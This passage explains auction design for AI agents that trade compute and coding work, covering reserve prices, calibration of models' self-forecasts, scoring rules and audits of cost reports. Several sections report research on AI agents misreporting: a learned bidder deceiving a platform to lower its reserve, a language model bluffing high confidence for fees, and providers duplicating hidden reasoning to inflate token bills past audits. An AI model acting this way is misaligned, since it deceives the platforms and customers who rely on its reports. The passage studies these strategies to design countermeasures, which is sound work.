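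To use this method, a platform has to know how many agents did not bid, which it can find out by, for example, making agents register before they bid. It could also run some auctions with a lower reserve, which may reduce revenue at first but reveals values that were hidden below the higher reserve.

### How an agent can lower its own reserve

Nedelec and colleagues calculate what an agent can gain by planning ahead. In their example, two agents have values drawn uniformly from [0,1]. The platform sets each agent's reserve from that agent's past bids, and sells to the highest bidder if the bid meets that bidder's reserve. The winner pays its reserve or the other bid, whichever is higher. If both agents bid their true values, both reserves are 0.5, and each agent expects a profit of 1/12, or about 0.083.

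Now suppose one agent still reports honestly when its value *v* is above 0.5, but reports

1/(4(1 − *v*))

when its value is lower. It reports 0.25 for a value of 0, about 0.31 for a value of 0.2, and about 0.42 for a value of 0.4. Take any price *r* between 0.25 and 0.5. The agent's report is at least *r* when *v* is at least 1 − 1/(4*r*), which happens with probability 1/(4*r*). On its own, the agent therefore appears to be worth *r* × 1/(4*r*) = ¼ to the platform at every price in this range. Marginal revenue, and with it the virtual value, is zero there, whereas honest reports below 0.5 had negative virtual values.

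The platform now loses nothing by accepting all the agent's reports, so it can cut the agent's reserve to 0.25, the lowest report it ever sees. If the platform would not break the tie in the agent's favour, the agent can adjust its reports very slightly to make the lower reserve strictly better for the platform. The agent's expected profit becomes

¼(ln 2 − ½) + 1/12 ≈ 0.132,

which Nedelec and colleagues report as a 57 percent gain.

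The agent overbids when its value is low and sometimes loses money, a strategy Nedelec and colleagues sum up as "Lose small to win big." With a value of 0.1, it reports 0.28, and if it wins, it pays at least 0.25. On average it loses money at values below about 0.26 and profits at values between 0.26 and 0.5, and these losses and profits nearly cancel. Almost all of the gain comes from values above 0.5, where the agent reports its true value but may now pay as little as 0.25 instead of 0.5.

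The platform might never notice, because its average revenue is still 5/12. The agent's extra payments at low values exactly offset its savings at high ones. The honest rival's profit doesn't change, and the total value of the jobs that run rises by 8 percent because the slot is idle less often. The harm is to the platform's records, in which this agent's delay cost is now never below 0.25. If the platform used those records to decide how many processors to buy, it would overestimate how urgent its least urgent jobs are.

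Once both agents plan ahead, the platform does lose revenue. Nedelec and colleagues find an equilibrium in which each agent earns what it would in a second-price auction with no reserve. The platform therefore gains nothing from estimating the reserve. In this example, each agent earns 1/6 and the platform earns 1/3. Competition weakens the incentive to plan ahead, since the gain from the same strategy falls to 33 percent against two honest rivals and 20 percent against three.

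### Why a trained bidder could find this by itself

An agent can learn to bid below its value without knowing any of this algebra. Suppose it can adjust only a factor *α* by which it multiplies its value, like the one in the bidding algorithm of Harris and colleagues. Against one honest rival, its long-run profit in the example is (7*α* − 5*α*²)/24. If it starts with honest bids (*α* = 1), cutting every bid by 1 percent raises this profit by about 1.5 percent. An algorithm that keeps any change that raises its profit will keep cutting until *α* is 0.7, where it earns over a fifth more than it would by bidding honestly.

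The result depends on the period over which the operator measures profit. If training scores each auction separately, it treats the reserve as fixed, and honest bidding gets the best score. If training scores a month of auctions and the platform updates its reserves every week, the score includes the effect of the agent's bids on its own reserve, so the agent can learn to deceive the platform without being told to.

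Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, trained a simple neural network by gradient descent on this kind of long-run profit, and it did much better than honest bidding. The main obstacle was that a tiny change in the bids can make the platform's best reserve jump, in one case from 0.18 to 0.58, which cut the agent's profit from 0.14 to 0.09. Training worked once they replaced the profit function with a smoother one.

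Training that network still required knowing how the seller calculates reserves. *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement. Its algorithm tries a range of strategies and shifts towards those that earn more profit. In an auction of two items between two bidders, for which nobody had previously worked out a manipulation, the strategic bidder earned 54 percent more than it would have by bidding honestly. A platform therefore can't protect itself by keeping its pricing algorithm secret or making it complicated.

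### What it costs to keep the reports honest

A platform can calculate each agent's reserve from the other agents' bids, so that an agent can't lower its own reserve. This works only if the agents are similar. If A's values are uniform on [0,1] and B's on [0,2], the platform would give A a reserve of 1, which shuts A out, and B a reserve of 0.5, half what it should be. *Learning in repeated auctions* points out that revenue-maximizing auctions matter most when bidders differ, the case in which this method fails. Copies of one model might be similar enough, but their costs may also be correlated.

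Other methods rely on agents being impatient. In one, the platform sells to a single buyer over *T* rounds. It offers random prices for the first *T*^(2/3) rounds, then calculates the best price and charges it until the end. A buyer that lies during the random phase immediately buys at a loss or misses a bargain, while any benefit comes later. With a million rounds, the random phase lasts 10,000. If the buyer values each round 10 percent less than the one before, it can profit from at most about 210 lies, too few to move the price much. If it discounts by 1 percent per round, the limit rises to about 2,200.

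Every such method fails against a fully patient buyer. Kareem Amin and colleagues proved in 2013 that for any pricing rule, there is a distribution of buyer values between 0 and 1 for which the seller earns on average at least 1/12 less per round than it would by charging an honest buyer the best price. AI agents have no natural impatience, so how much they discount future profit depends on their training and their operators. Replacing an agent every week doesn't make the bidding short-sighted if the operator chooses each new agent for its effect on a year's profit.

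A simpler option is to commit to a reserve and never revise it, so honest bidding is again optimal in every round. A small error in the reserve costs the platform little, but it can't correct a large one later. The platform should base the reserve on outside information, such as what similar capacity sells for elsewhere. If it used bids from a trial period instead, agents that knew this would manipulate those bids.

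The platform can also drop the reserve and recruit one more bidder without losing expected revenue, by Bulow and Klemperer's theorem. To prove this for *n* + 1 agents with the same regular prior, suppose the platform runs the optimal auction among *n* of them and gives the slot to the last agent for free if it doesn't sell. This mechanism earns the same as the optimal auction with *n* agents, and it always allocates the slot. Among auctions that always allocate the slot, the second-price auction earns the most because it picks the agent with the highest virtual value. So a second-price auction with all *n* + 1 agents earns at least as much as the optimal auction with *n*.

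A second-price auction with no reserve therefore earns at least (*n* − 1)/*n* of the optimal revenue even if the platform recruits no extra agent, or 90 percent with ten similar agents. With two agents and uniform values, the platform loses a fifth of its revenue by dropping the reserve if the agents are honest, and nothing if both have already learned to manipulate the reserve. Having no reserve is probably the best choice for a platform with many similar bidders. Any recruit has to be a real competitor, so a second agent from the same operator doesn't count.

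### Learning the quality of an agent's work

A platform that buys work may need to learn each supplier's quality while asking about its costs. *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) designs an auction for a user who sends a stream of queries to competing language-model providers. Each provider reports its cost per token. The user estimates from past answers how well each provider handles each kind of query, and wants to choose the provider with the highest quality minus virtual cost.

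Learning makes payments hard to calculate. To find a winner's threshold, the platform has to know whether the provider would still have won with a higher report. But a higher report would have sent some earlier queries to other providers, so the user would have learned different things and later made different choices, which the records don't show.

One solution is to separate learning from bidding. The user first tries every provider in turn, whatever they report, then stops learning and runs auctions with the resulting estimates. Moshe Babaioff and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, every rule without randomness must separate the two this way for honesty to be a dominant strategy. This separation slows learning. Over *T* queries, the total loss from imperfect choices grows like *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for the best learning methods when nobody lies. For a million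 queries, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Patra and colleagues recover the √*T* rate by adding randomness. Before the first query, the platform takes each reported cost *c* and, with a small probability *μ*, raises it to a random number between *c* and the highest possible cost, *c̄*. It then applies a learning rule under which a lower cost never wins a provider fewer queries. The platform pays providers their reported cost for each query they win. If it raised a provider's report, it also pays that provider a bonus of (*c̄* − *c*)/*μ* per query. Myerson's formula requires the area under the curve relating a provider's report to its chance of winning. The random increase samples one point on this curve, and the bonus is scaled so that its average equals the area.

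For example, suppose a provider's cost is 0.3, the highest possible cost is 1, and the provider would win a query with any report up to 0.5. The platform raises the provider's report with probability *μ*. If it does, the provider still wins with probability 2/7 and then receives a bonus of 0.7/*μ*. The average bonus is *μ* × 2/7 × 0.7/*μ* = 0.2, which brings the total to the threshold of 0.5. But if *μ* is 1 percent, the provider has a 99 percent chance of receiving only its cost on every query, and a small chance of receiving a bonus of 70 per query. A smaller *μ* changes the choice of provider less often but makes payments more erratic. The theorem assumes that operators are indifferent to this risk, but few would be.

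In simulations with four providers and synthetic data, the total loss grew at about the predicted rate. To calculate virtual costs, the method also assumes that the user already knows the distribution of each provider's costs. If the user estimates that distribution from the providers' earlier reports, the providers have the same reason to distort those reports as the agent that lowered its own reserve.

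### When a new model changes the distribution

All these estimates assume that future values come from the same distribution as past ones, which *Learning in repeated auctions* calls crucial. A model update can suddenly make this assumption false, because the upgraded agent may need half as many tokens for the same job or find ways to reschedule work that used to be urgent. The new model may also bid differently on jobs whose values haven't changed, for instance because its developers trained it to maximize long-run profit and the old one to maximize profit in single auctions. The platform can't tell from the bids alone whether the agent's values have changed or only the way it bids.

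Suppose two agents have delay costs uniform on [0,1], so the platform uses a reserve of 0.5. If an update doubles their delay costs, the old reserve is half the optimal one, but the platform still earns 0.75 on average out of a possible 0.83. If an update halves their delay costs, no agent bids above the reserve, so the platform earns nothing instead of 0.21 and learns almost nothing about the new distribution. A platform should therefore lower or drop its reserve after a major update, until it has enough new bids to set another.

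After agents switch to a new model, a million bids from the old one only make the platform more confident in the wrong estimate. Recording which model produced each bid lets the platform discard the outdated ones, but leaves a much smaller sample. Going from 10,000 bids to 100 makes the margin of error about ten times as wide. If many operators use the same model and upgrade in the same week, the platform loses most of its useful data at once.

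## When an agent does not know its own cost

Incentive compatibility removes an agent's reason to lie about its cost, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misjudging that cost. When a platform buys work in a second-price auction, an agent's best strategy is to report what it expects the work to cost. If that expectation is wrong, an honest report is misleading. Myerson's theorem rules out this error by assuming that every agent knows its type (here, its cost).

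An agent that doesn't know its exact cost can report its average cost instead. If a job is equally likely to cost $1 or $3, the agent's best report is $2, provided its operator cares only about average profit. Problems arise when the agent's estimate of the average is wrong.

### Why the auction favours the largest underestimate

Suppose a job would cost an agent $1.00, but the agent forecasts $0.20 and honestly reports that forecast. A rival accurately reports $0.60. The first agent wins and receives $0.60, so its operator loses $0.40. The job also costs $0.40 more than if the rival had done it. With accurate reports, the rival would have won and received $1.00, so the error saves the platform $0.40. The platform has little reason to object until operators that keep losing money leave or abandon jobs halfway.

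When the platform sells capacity, the agent that most overestimates its job's value has the same advantage. If the photo sorter from the nine o'clock example thinks its $1 job is worth $12, it wins the hour and pays the shop's $9.

A supplier may report a low cost because its cost is low or because it has underestimated it, and either can win it the auction. Suppose every supplier's true cost is $1.00 and every forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between $0.50 and $1.50, so each supplier is right on average. With three bidders, the second-lowest report, which sets the winner's payment, averages $1.00, and the winner breaks even on average. With ten, it averages $0.68, so the winner loses $0.32 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Recruiting more bidders makes it worse, although Bulow and Klemperer's theorem favours doing so when bidders know their values.

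The suppliers in this example could avoid losses by recognizing that their forecasts contain no information and always reporting $1.00. Their reports would then be calibrated, meaning that jobs with a forecast of $1.00 cost $1.00 on average. A calibrated winner is paid at least its own report, so it does not lose money on average, provided that the rivals' bids contain no further information about its cost. But if every supplier reports $1.00, the platform can only choose at random. To choose well, it also needs forecasts with discrimination, meaning that they rank jobs and agents in the right order.

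In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two agents that review code. One states 70 percent confidence in every submission. The other states 95 percent for correct submissions and 30 percent for incorrect ones. If 70 percent of submissions are correct, the first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct submissions from incorrect ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and it reflects both properties. Lower is better, and the first agent scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.03.

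### MarketBench

Asking agents for forecasts is worthwhile if they know something about a task that the platform doesn't. Suppose a task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 and can solve 60 percent of such tasks, and a strong agent costs $3 and can solve 90 percent, independently of the first. Always using the strong agent yields an average net value of $6, and always using the cheap one yields $5. If each agent knows whether it can solve the task at hand, the platform can use the cheap agent whenever that agent can solve the task, the strong agent when only the strong one can, and neither when both would fail. This raises the average to $7.92.

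In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models have this kind of self-knowledge. They gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests that show whether a fix works. Before each attempt, the model forecast its probability of success and its token use. Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the bid that each pair of forecasts implied.

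| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
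| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models had similar success rates but very different confidence. Only the two Claude models' forecasts had better Brier scores than forecasting the average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated their token use. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, an essay by the same two researchers, gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as about 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini. (The paper's text gives 0.02 as the overall figure, but its summary table gives 0.19.) The prompt contained the task and its tests but apparently did not describe the multi-step environment the model would work in, which may explain part of the underestimate.

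In the auction, each model bid alone against a secret reserve between $0 and $1, so "winning" meant bidding below the reserve rather than beating another model. A model that failed a task faced a $2 penalty. With a stated success probability of *p*, its break-even bid was

(token cost + 2(1 − *p*))/*p*.

Token costs were small, so stated confidence mostly determined the bid. Without them, a model that states 92.9 percent confidence bids $0.15 and beats 85 percent of reserves, close to the share Gemini actually beat. If Gemini had stated its true success rate, it would have bid $0.48 and won about half the time. A model that states less than two-thirds confidence bids over $1 and cannot win, which explains why GPT-5.2 rarely won, although it solved as many tasks as Gemini.

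Gemini also earned the most, about 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents. But these profits appear to leave out the $2 penalty, which Gemini would have owed on about a fifth of the tasks it won. With the penalty included and the same stated confidence on every task, Gemini would have earned 6 or 7 cents. With an accurate forecast of 80.6 percent, it would have earned 11 cents, because it would have turned down jobs that paid too little to cover the risk of failure. With perfect predictions of which tasks it could solve, a model would have earned between 23 and 39 cents, depending on the model.

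Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model a card that summarized its record on the other tasks: its success rate, its average stated confidence and how far it had underestimated tokens. The average stated probability rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 percent, and the median token ratio rose from 0.19 to 0.25. Gemini won fewer auctions and OpenAI's models won more. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. The card described how good each model was in general but included little about which tasks it would fail, and the models' forecasts were still slightly worse than stating the average success rate every time.

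In a separate experiment, the six models bid against one another for 50 of the tasks. An operator chose each winner by a score that combined the asking price, the stated probability and a penalty for failure. This auction is not incentive-compatible. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone under the same restrictions. Fradkin and Krishnan also replaced the bidding with a central router, which assigned every task to a model in a single call to GPT-5.2-pro. The router solved 27 tasks, and a rerun of the market solved 23, largely because Gemini won too often and then failed. With the record cards, the market solved 28.

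The comparison is suggestive at best, because the same market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another. There was also little to gain from choosing models better. In a stronger software environment, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of these tasks, and picking the right model for every task would have solved 42. A market is more useful when its agents differ more than these six did.

### Harder tasks and newer results

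All six models date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Other studies mostly cover the same generation or older ones, so it isn't clear how well current models forecast their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested on 1,140 short Python tasks was overconfident, though most distinguished easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. Overconfidence seemed to shrink in more capable Claude models, but not in more capable GPT or Llama models.

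The errors are larger on harder work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 coding tasks that required changes to several files. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 percent on average, but it solved 22 percent of the tasks. When the models judged finished solutions, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73 percent against a true success rate of 35 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61 percent against 27 percent.

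Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a higher probability of success to a task it would solve than to one it would fail. Guessing would score 50 percent. With estimates made before starting the tasks, Gemini scored 53 percent, GPT 62 and Claude 64, with wide margins of error. Rescaling GPT's estimates afterwards almost eliminated its average calibration error but left the order of the tasks unchanged, so it can't help the platform choose which jobs to give GPT.

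Forecasts of token use have the same weakness. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected the code before estimating how many tokens a fix would take. Across 500 tasks, the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models underestimated. Two runs of one agent on the same task could differ by a factor of 30, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore predict only the average. *TokenCast* (2026) presents a newer method that updates its forecast as the agent works. This could warn an operator about an expensive job, but only after the auction has set the price.

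### The cost of finding out

An agent can often improve its forecast by studying the job first, but studying also costs money. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many tokens to make the forecast as to do the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 32 percent as many, and two older Claude models used more than twice as many. If ten agents each spend 32 percent of a job's cost to prepare a bid, the bids together cost over three times as much as the job.

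Larson and Sandholm, in *Miscomputing Ratio* (2003), analyse bidders who must compute what an item is worth to them before a second-price auction. If computing is free but has a deadline, each bidder's best strategy is to work only on its own valuation until time runs out and then bid honestly. If computing costs money, how much a bidder should compute depends on what its rivals do. A bidder may even pay to estimate a rival's value, to avoid studying an item that the rival is sure to win.

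A simplified version of one of their examples shows the waste. Two agents want a slot that is worth $10 to either of them, but an agent can bid only after studying its job. Studying costs each agent a private amount, equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. If both study, the price rises to $10 and both lose what they spent. In equilibrium, an agent studies only if its cost is below $5. A quarter of the time both agents study, and another quarter of the time neither does, so the slot goes unsold. The average net gain, including the platform's revenue, is $5. It would be $6.67 if the agent with the lower cost always studied and the other never did.

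Larson and Sandholm show that a tiny charge for computing can help bidders. Suppose two agents would value a slot at $9 and $6 after computing, and both know this in advance. If computing is free, the weaker agent loses nothing by computing and bidding, so the stronger one pays $6 and gains $3. With a charge of one cent, the weaker agent stays out, and the stronger one gets the slot for nothing and gains $8.99. The platform loses the $6, so a platform that wants revenue should avoid this charge. The total gain, including the platform's, was already as high as possible without the charge.

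Another way to reduce the expense is to auction jobs in batches. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) simulated a labour market in which 25 AI agents hired one another and paid for the computation they used. A contract for a single task could not cover the cost of deciding how to bid, choose a supplier and pay, so they used contracts for ten similar tasks. Batching also averages out some of the random variation in cost, but it does not correct a consistent underestimate.

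### Correcting the bids

Many errors follow a pattern, so the platform can try to correct them before it chooses a winner. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), which is unrelated to the GPU billing system of the same name, splits a question into steps and lets models compete for each one. Each model gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. A calibrator trained on past results groups similar tasks and converts this score into an estimated chance of success. The step goes to the model with the best combination of estimated success and low cost.

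For one Grok model, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also compared the auction with simply using a strong single model:

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
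| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific figures) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks. Calibration reversed this, though it barely helped on SciCode, where the calibrator had been trained on competitive programming rather than scientific code. The AIME result is based on only 30 problems.

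These models received no payment, so they had no reason to manipulate the calibrator. In an auction with money, correcting an agent's report can give the agent a reason to misreport. The agent that forecasts $0.20 for a job that will cost it $1.00 underestimates its cost fivefold. If the platform knows this, it can multiply the report by five, and the job correctly goes to the rival at $0.60. But an agent that still believes its own forecast now has a reason to report $0.10. The platform corrects this to $0.50, so the agent wins and is paid $0.60. It expects a profit of $0.40 but loses $0.40. A safer approach is to show the agent its record, as Fradkin and Krishnan did, and let it correct its own bid. An agent that accepts the evidence then has no reason to undo the correction.

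### Weighting bids by track record

Fradkin and Krishnan propose giving each agent a quality score for how well its past forecasts matched the results, and ranking agents by a combination of score and bid. The score would favour an expensive agent with accurate forecasts over a cheap one that often fails. It works best if the agent's errors are stable and nobody is trying to manipulate it.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study what happens when reputation is the only check on exaggeration. An agent knows its chance of success and tells a user whether its confidence is high or low. It earns a fee whenever the user gives it the task, even if it fails. They prove that honesty is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. A user who believed that the agent was always honest would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so bluffing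 would not damage the agent's reputation.

They then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success, so it could not make a forecasting error. It still claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the incentive doubled its overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell by half. A platform that sees only the reports cannot tell how much of the exaggeration is strategic, and a model card of past errors would not address the strategic part.

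The record may also be easy to falsify. *AgentValve* (2026) describes measurements of public registries in which agents rate one another. A single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100, and submitting a rating cost less than 6 cents on the Ethereum blockchain. A platform should therefore rely on results it has observed itself. It should also discount those results after a model update.

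### Paying for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster in such a way that stating its true belief maximizes its expected payment. The Brier score can be turned into one. Suppose the platform pays $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. An agent that believes it has a 60 percent chance of success expects

- $0.76 if it reports 60 percent;
- $0.67 if it reports 90 percent.

This rewards both honesty and the effort of making a good forecast, but it stops working once the same report also decides who gets the job. If the platform gives a job worth $0.20 in profit to any agent that reports at least 80 percent, the agent loses $0.04 of its forecasting payment by reporting 80 percent and gains $0.20 from the job. Multiplying the forecasting payment by more than five would deter this agent, but not one that believes its chance is 79 percent and needs to exaggerate by only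 one point. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) argues that, in general, a rule which approves some reports and rejects others moves an agent's best report away from its belief. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes offsetting the benefit of winning so that agents gain only from accuracy. The platform also cannot score a losing agent's forecast, because that agent never attempts the task.

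Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, avoid the conflict by building the reward for accuracy into the price of the job. The auction works like Artola Velasco and colleagues' reverse second-price auction, except that it pays for the actual result instead of the promised quality. A provider's score is the value of a successful answer times the provider's stated chance of success, minus its stated cost. The auction credits the winner with the value of a successful answer if the buyer accepts the answer, or zero if not, and subtracts the runner-up's score in either case.

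Suppose a correct answer is worth $10. Provider A believes it has a 90 percent chance of success at a cost of $2, so its score is 7. Provider B has a 70 percent chance at a cost of $1, so its score is 6. A wins, and it receives $4 if it succeeds and must pay $6 if it fails. On average it receives $3, which leaves a profit of $1 after its $2 cost. As in other second-price auctions, A could not change these payments by exaggerating.

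If A's real chance is only 60 percent, it breaks even on the payments and loses the $2 it spends on the work. This gives its operator a strong reason to improve its forecasts, but the auction has still chosen the wrong provider, since A's true score is 4 and B's is 6. Chen and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is optimal given what a provider believes, and that the size of the errors limits the loss from choosing the wrong provider. If every score is within $1 of the truth, the winner is at most $2 worse than the best choice. The buyer must also judge the answers reliably, and providers need a deposit to cover the payments they owe when they fail.

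In tests on six benchmarks, this auction achieved a better trade-off between quality and cost than five central routers, though sometimes only by a tiny margin. Small neural networks trained on each model's past results made the forecasts, without asking the models about themselves. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) also predicts success on coding tasks without the agent's own assessment, using features of the task and separate estimates of the ability of the model and of the software around it. An operator could use such a predictor to prepare its agent's bids, adding what only the operator knows, such as which tools and files the agent will have. The operator would still bear the loss from a bad forecast, so it would have reason to keep the predictor accurate.

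## Checking cost reports against meters, evidence and other agents

An agent that knows its exact cost can still report a different one, and the platform usually can't check the operator's accounts. Myerson's auction works without this check. In the earlier example with costs of $4, $6 and $9, the cheapest supplier receives $6 whether it reports $4 or $5, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The platform therefore doesn't need to buy meters to catch this lie.

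Checking is useful when payments can't give agents a reason to report truthfully. Some platforms don't use payments, as when teams in one company queue for shared processors free of charge. Others reimburse a supplier's costs, so a supplier that overstates its costs by a dollar receives an extra dollar. A platform may also want to reduce the information rent, which is $2 for the $4 supplier.

Without payments, getting honest reports can make jobs take much longer. Suppose a platform must give one job to one of *n* machines, each better off without it, and can hold the winner to the running time it declared. *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (2016) cites a proof by Elias Koutsoupias that no rule under which honesty is optimal can guarantee an average time below (*n* + 1)/2 times that of the fastest machine. With ten machines, the job may take an average of 5.5 times as long as it would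 on the fastest one.

### Paying according to the measured cost

In *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, Ball and Pekkarinen (2026) study auctions of assets such as patent licences. Each bidder has a private forecast of what the asset will earn. After the sale, the seller can audit the winner's actual earnings and charge a share of them. The same analysis covers procurement with the signs reversed, where the platform reimburses a share *φ* of the winner's actual cost.

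Reimbursement reduces the rent because it makes exaggeration less profitable. Without it, a supplier can report a cost 10 cents above its own and, if it wins on the same terms as a supplier that really has that cost, keep the extra 10 cents. If the platform measures the cost afterwards and reimburses half of it, the exaggerating supplier gets 5 cents less than the other would, so it keeps only 5 cents. When measurement is free, the virtual cost becomes

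*c* + (1 − *φ*) *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*).

With *φ* = 0, this is Myerson's formula. With *φ* = 1, it is the true cost.

In the earlier example, two suppliers have costs uniform on [0,1] and the work is worth 1 to the platform. If the platform reimburses half the measured cost, the virtual cost falls from 2*c* to 1.5*c*, and the platform hires suppliers with costs up to ⅔ instead of ½. The winner receives half its measured cost plus half its threshold.

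| Suppliers' costs | Myerson's auction | With half the cost reimbursed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | Cheaper supplier receives 0.40 | Cheaper supplier receives 0.35 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | Cheaper supplier receives 0.50 | Cheaper supplier receives 0.45 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | Platform buys nothing | Cheaper supplier receives 0.63 |

The platform's average gain rises from 0.42 to 0.52. If it reimburses the whole cost, it gains 0.67, which is everything the trade creates.

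Under full reimbursement, the winning supplier's profit is zero whatever it reports, so honest reporting is optimal only in the sense that no other report earns more. The supplier also has no reason to keep its costs down, and it may have a reason to inflate them. Suppose its operator can recover 30 cents of every dollar of padding, for example by running another customer's job on tokens that it bills to the platform. Padding is then profitable if the platform reimburses more than 70 cents per dollar. Ball and Pekkarinen put a ceiling on *φ* for this kind of reason.

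Audits also cost money, so the platform shouldn't audit everyone. Suppose there is only one supplier, the most the platform can reimburse is half, an audit costs 0.1, and the final cost equals the supplier's forecast plus a random error that averages zero. The best the platform can do is to offer two contracts:

- a flat price of 0.40 with no audit;
- 0.30 plus half the audited cost.

A supplier takes the flat price if it forecasts a cost below 0.2, takes the second contract if the forecast is between 0.2 and 0.6, and declines both if it is above 0.6. The platform gains 0.28 on average, compared with 0.25 from Myerson's take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5. If an audit cost more than 0.25, the platform would gain most by never auditing. With other cost distributions, the optimal contract can have the platform reimburse and audit only costs above some level, as in an insurance policy with an excess.

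Ball and Pekkarinen prove that a noisy audit works as well as a perfect one if its errors average zero and the operators are risk-neutral. A meter that consistently reads 10 percent high is therefore a bigger problem than one that reads 10 percent high half the time and 10 percent low the other half.

### How often to audit

In theory, a platform could make auditing almost free by checking only one job in a thousand and multiplying the penalty by a thousand. In practice, an operator can lose only what it has deposited or what a court will enforce. The rule for a limited penalty is simple. A lie doesn't pay if

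audit rate × chance that an audit detects the lie × penalty > gain from the lie.

Suppose a platform reimburses costs in full, and a supplier that spent $0.60 claims $1.00. The lie gains $0.40. The audit rate must exceed the following, where the penalty includes repaying the overcharge:

| Penalty | If an audit always detects the lie | If it detects the lie half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | 5% | 10% |
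| $2.00 | 20% | 40% |
| $0.50 | 80% | No rate is enough |

*Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to an auction where household devices trade electricity. The auction only approximates the best allocation, so devices can still profit from some lies under its VCG-style payments, and an immediate fine removes that profit. In the paper's simulations with learning agents, the fine needed to stop the lies matched the formula.

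Their model assumes that the platform never fines an honest agent, but real meters raise false alarms, and a large fine makes each one expensive. If the platform audits 10 percent of jobs, wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest reports it audits and charges $8, an honest operator loses 1.6 cents per job on average and will add that to its bids. Shao and colleagues allow a few percent for measurement error, which reduces false alarms but lets agents exaggerate by up to that much. The platform should also fine agents only for misstating what they spent, because fining them for wrong forecasts would punish honest errors as well.

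### Can anyone verify what AI providers report?

When a platform buys answers from AI providers, the measured cost is usually a token count reported by the provider. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token rewards miscounting even when the customer can read the whole answer, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways and the provider can report the split with the most tokens. Charging by the character removes this incentive, because the customer can count the characters. If every character costs the same, it is the only pricing rule that removes the incentive.

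Many models write long chains of reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees, so the customer can't check the bill by counting characters. *CoIn* (2025) proposed that the provider submit this text in sealed blocks to an auditor, who samples some and checks that they are relevant to the answer. In the paper's tests, this caught up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposed a statistical test in which the auditor sends a series of queries and accumulates evidence until it is strong enough to accuse the provider. The paper proved that the test always catches misreporting eventually and rarely accuses an honest provider.

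Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, then attacked both methods. They beat CoIn by submitting the genuine reasoning several times, since a copy is just as relevant as the original. This inflated the count by 1,469 percent on average, which would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. They beat the statistical test by mixing overstatements with understatements, and inflated the total by 51 percent. The test's guarantee therefore seems to depend on assumptions that a determined provider can violate. Both audits relied on evidence that the provider had produced, and *Token Inflation* concludes that honest billing needs evidence outside the provider's control.

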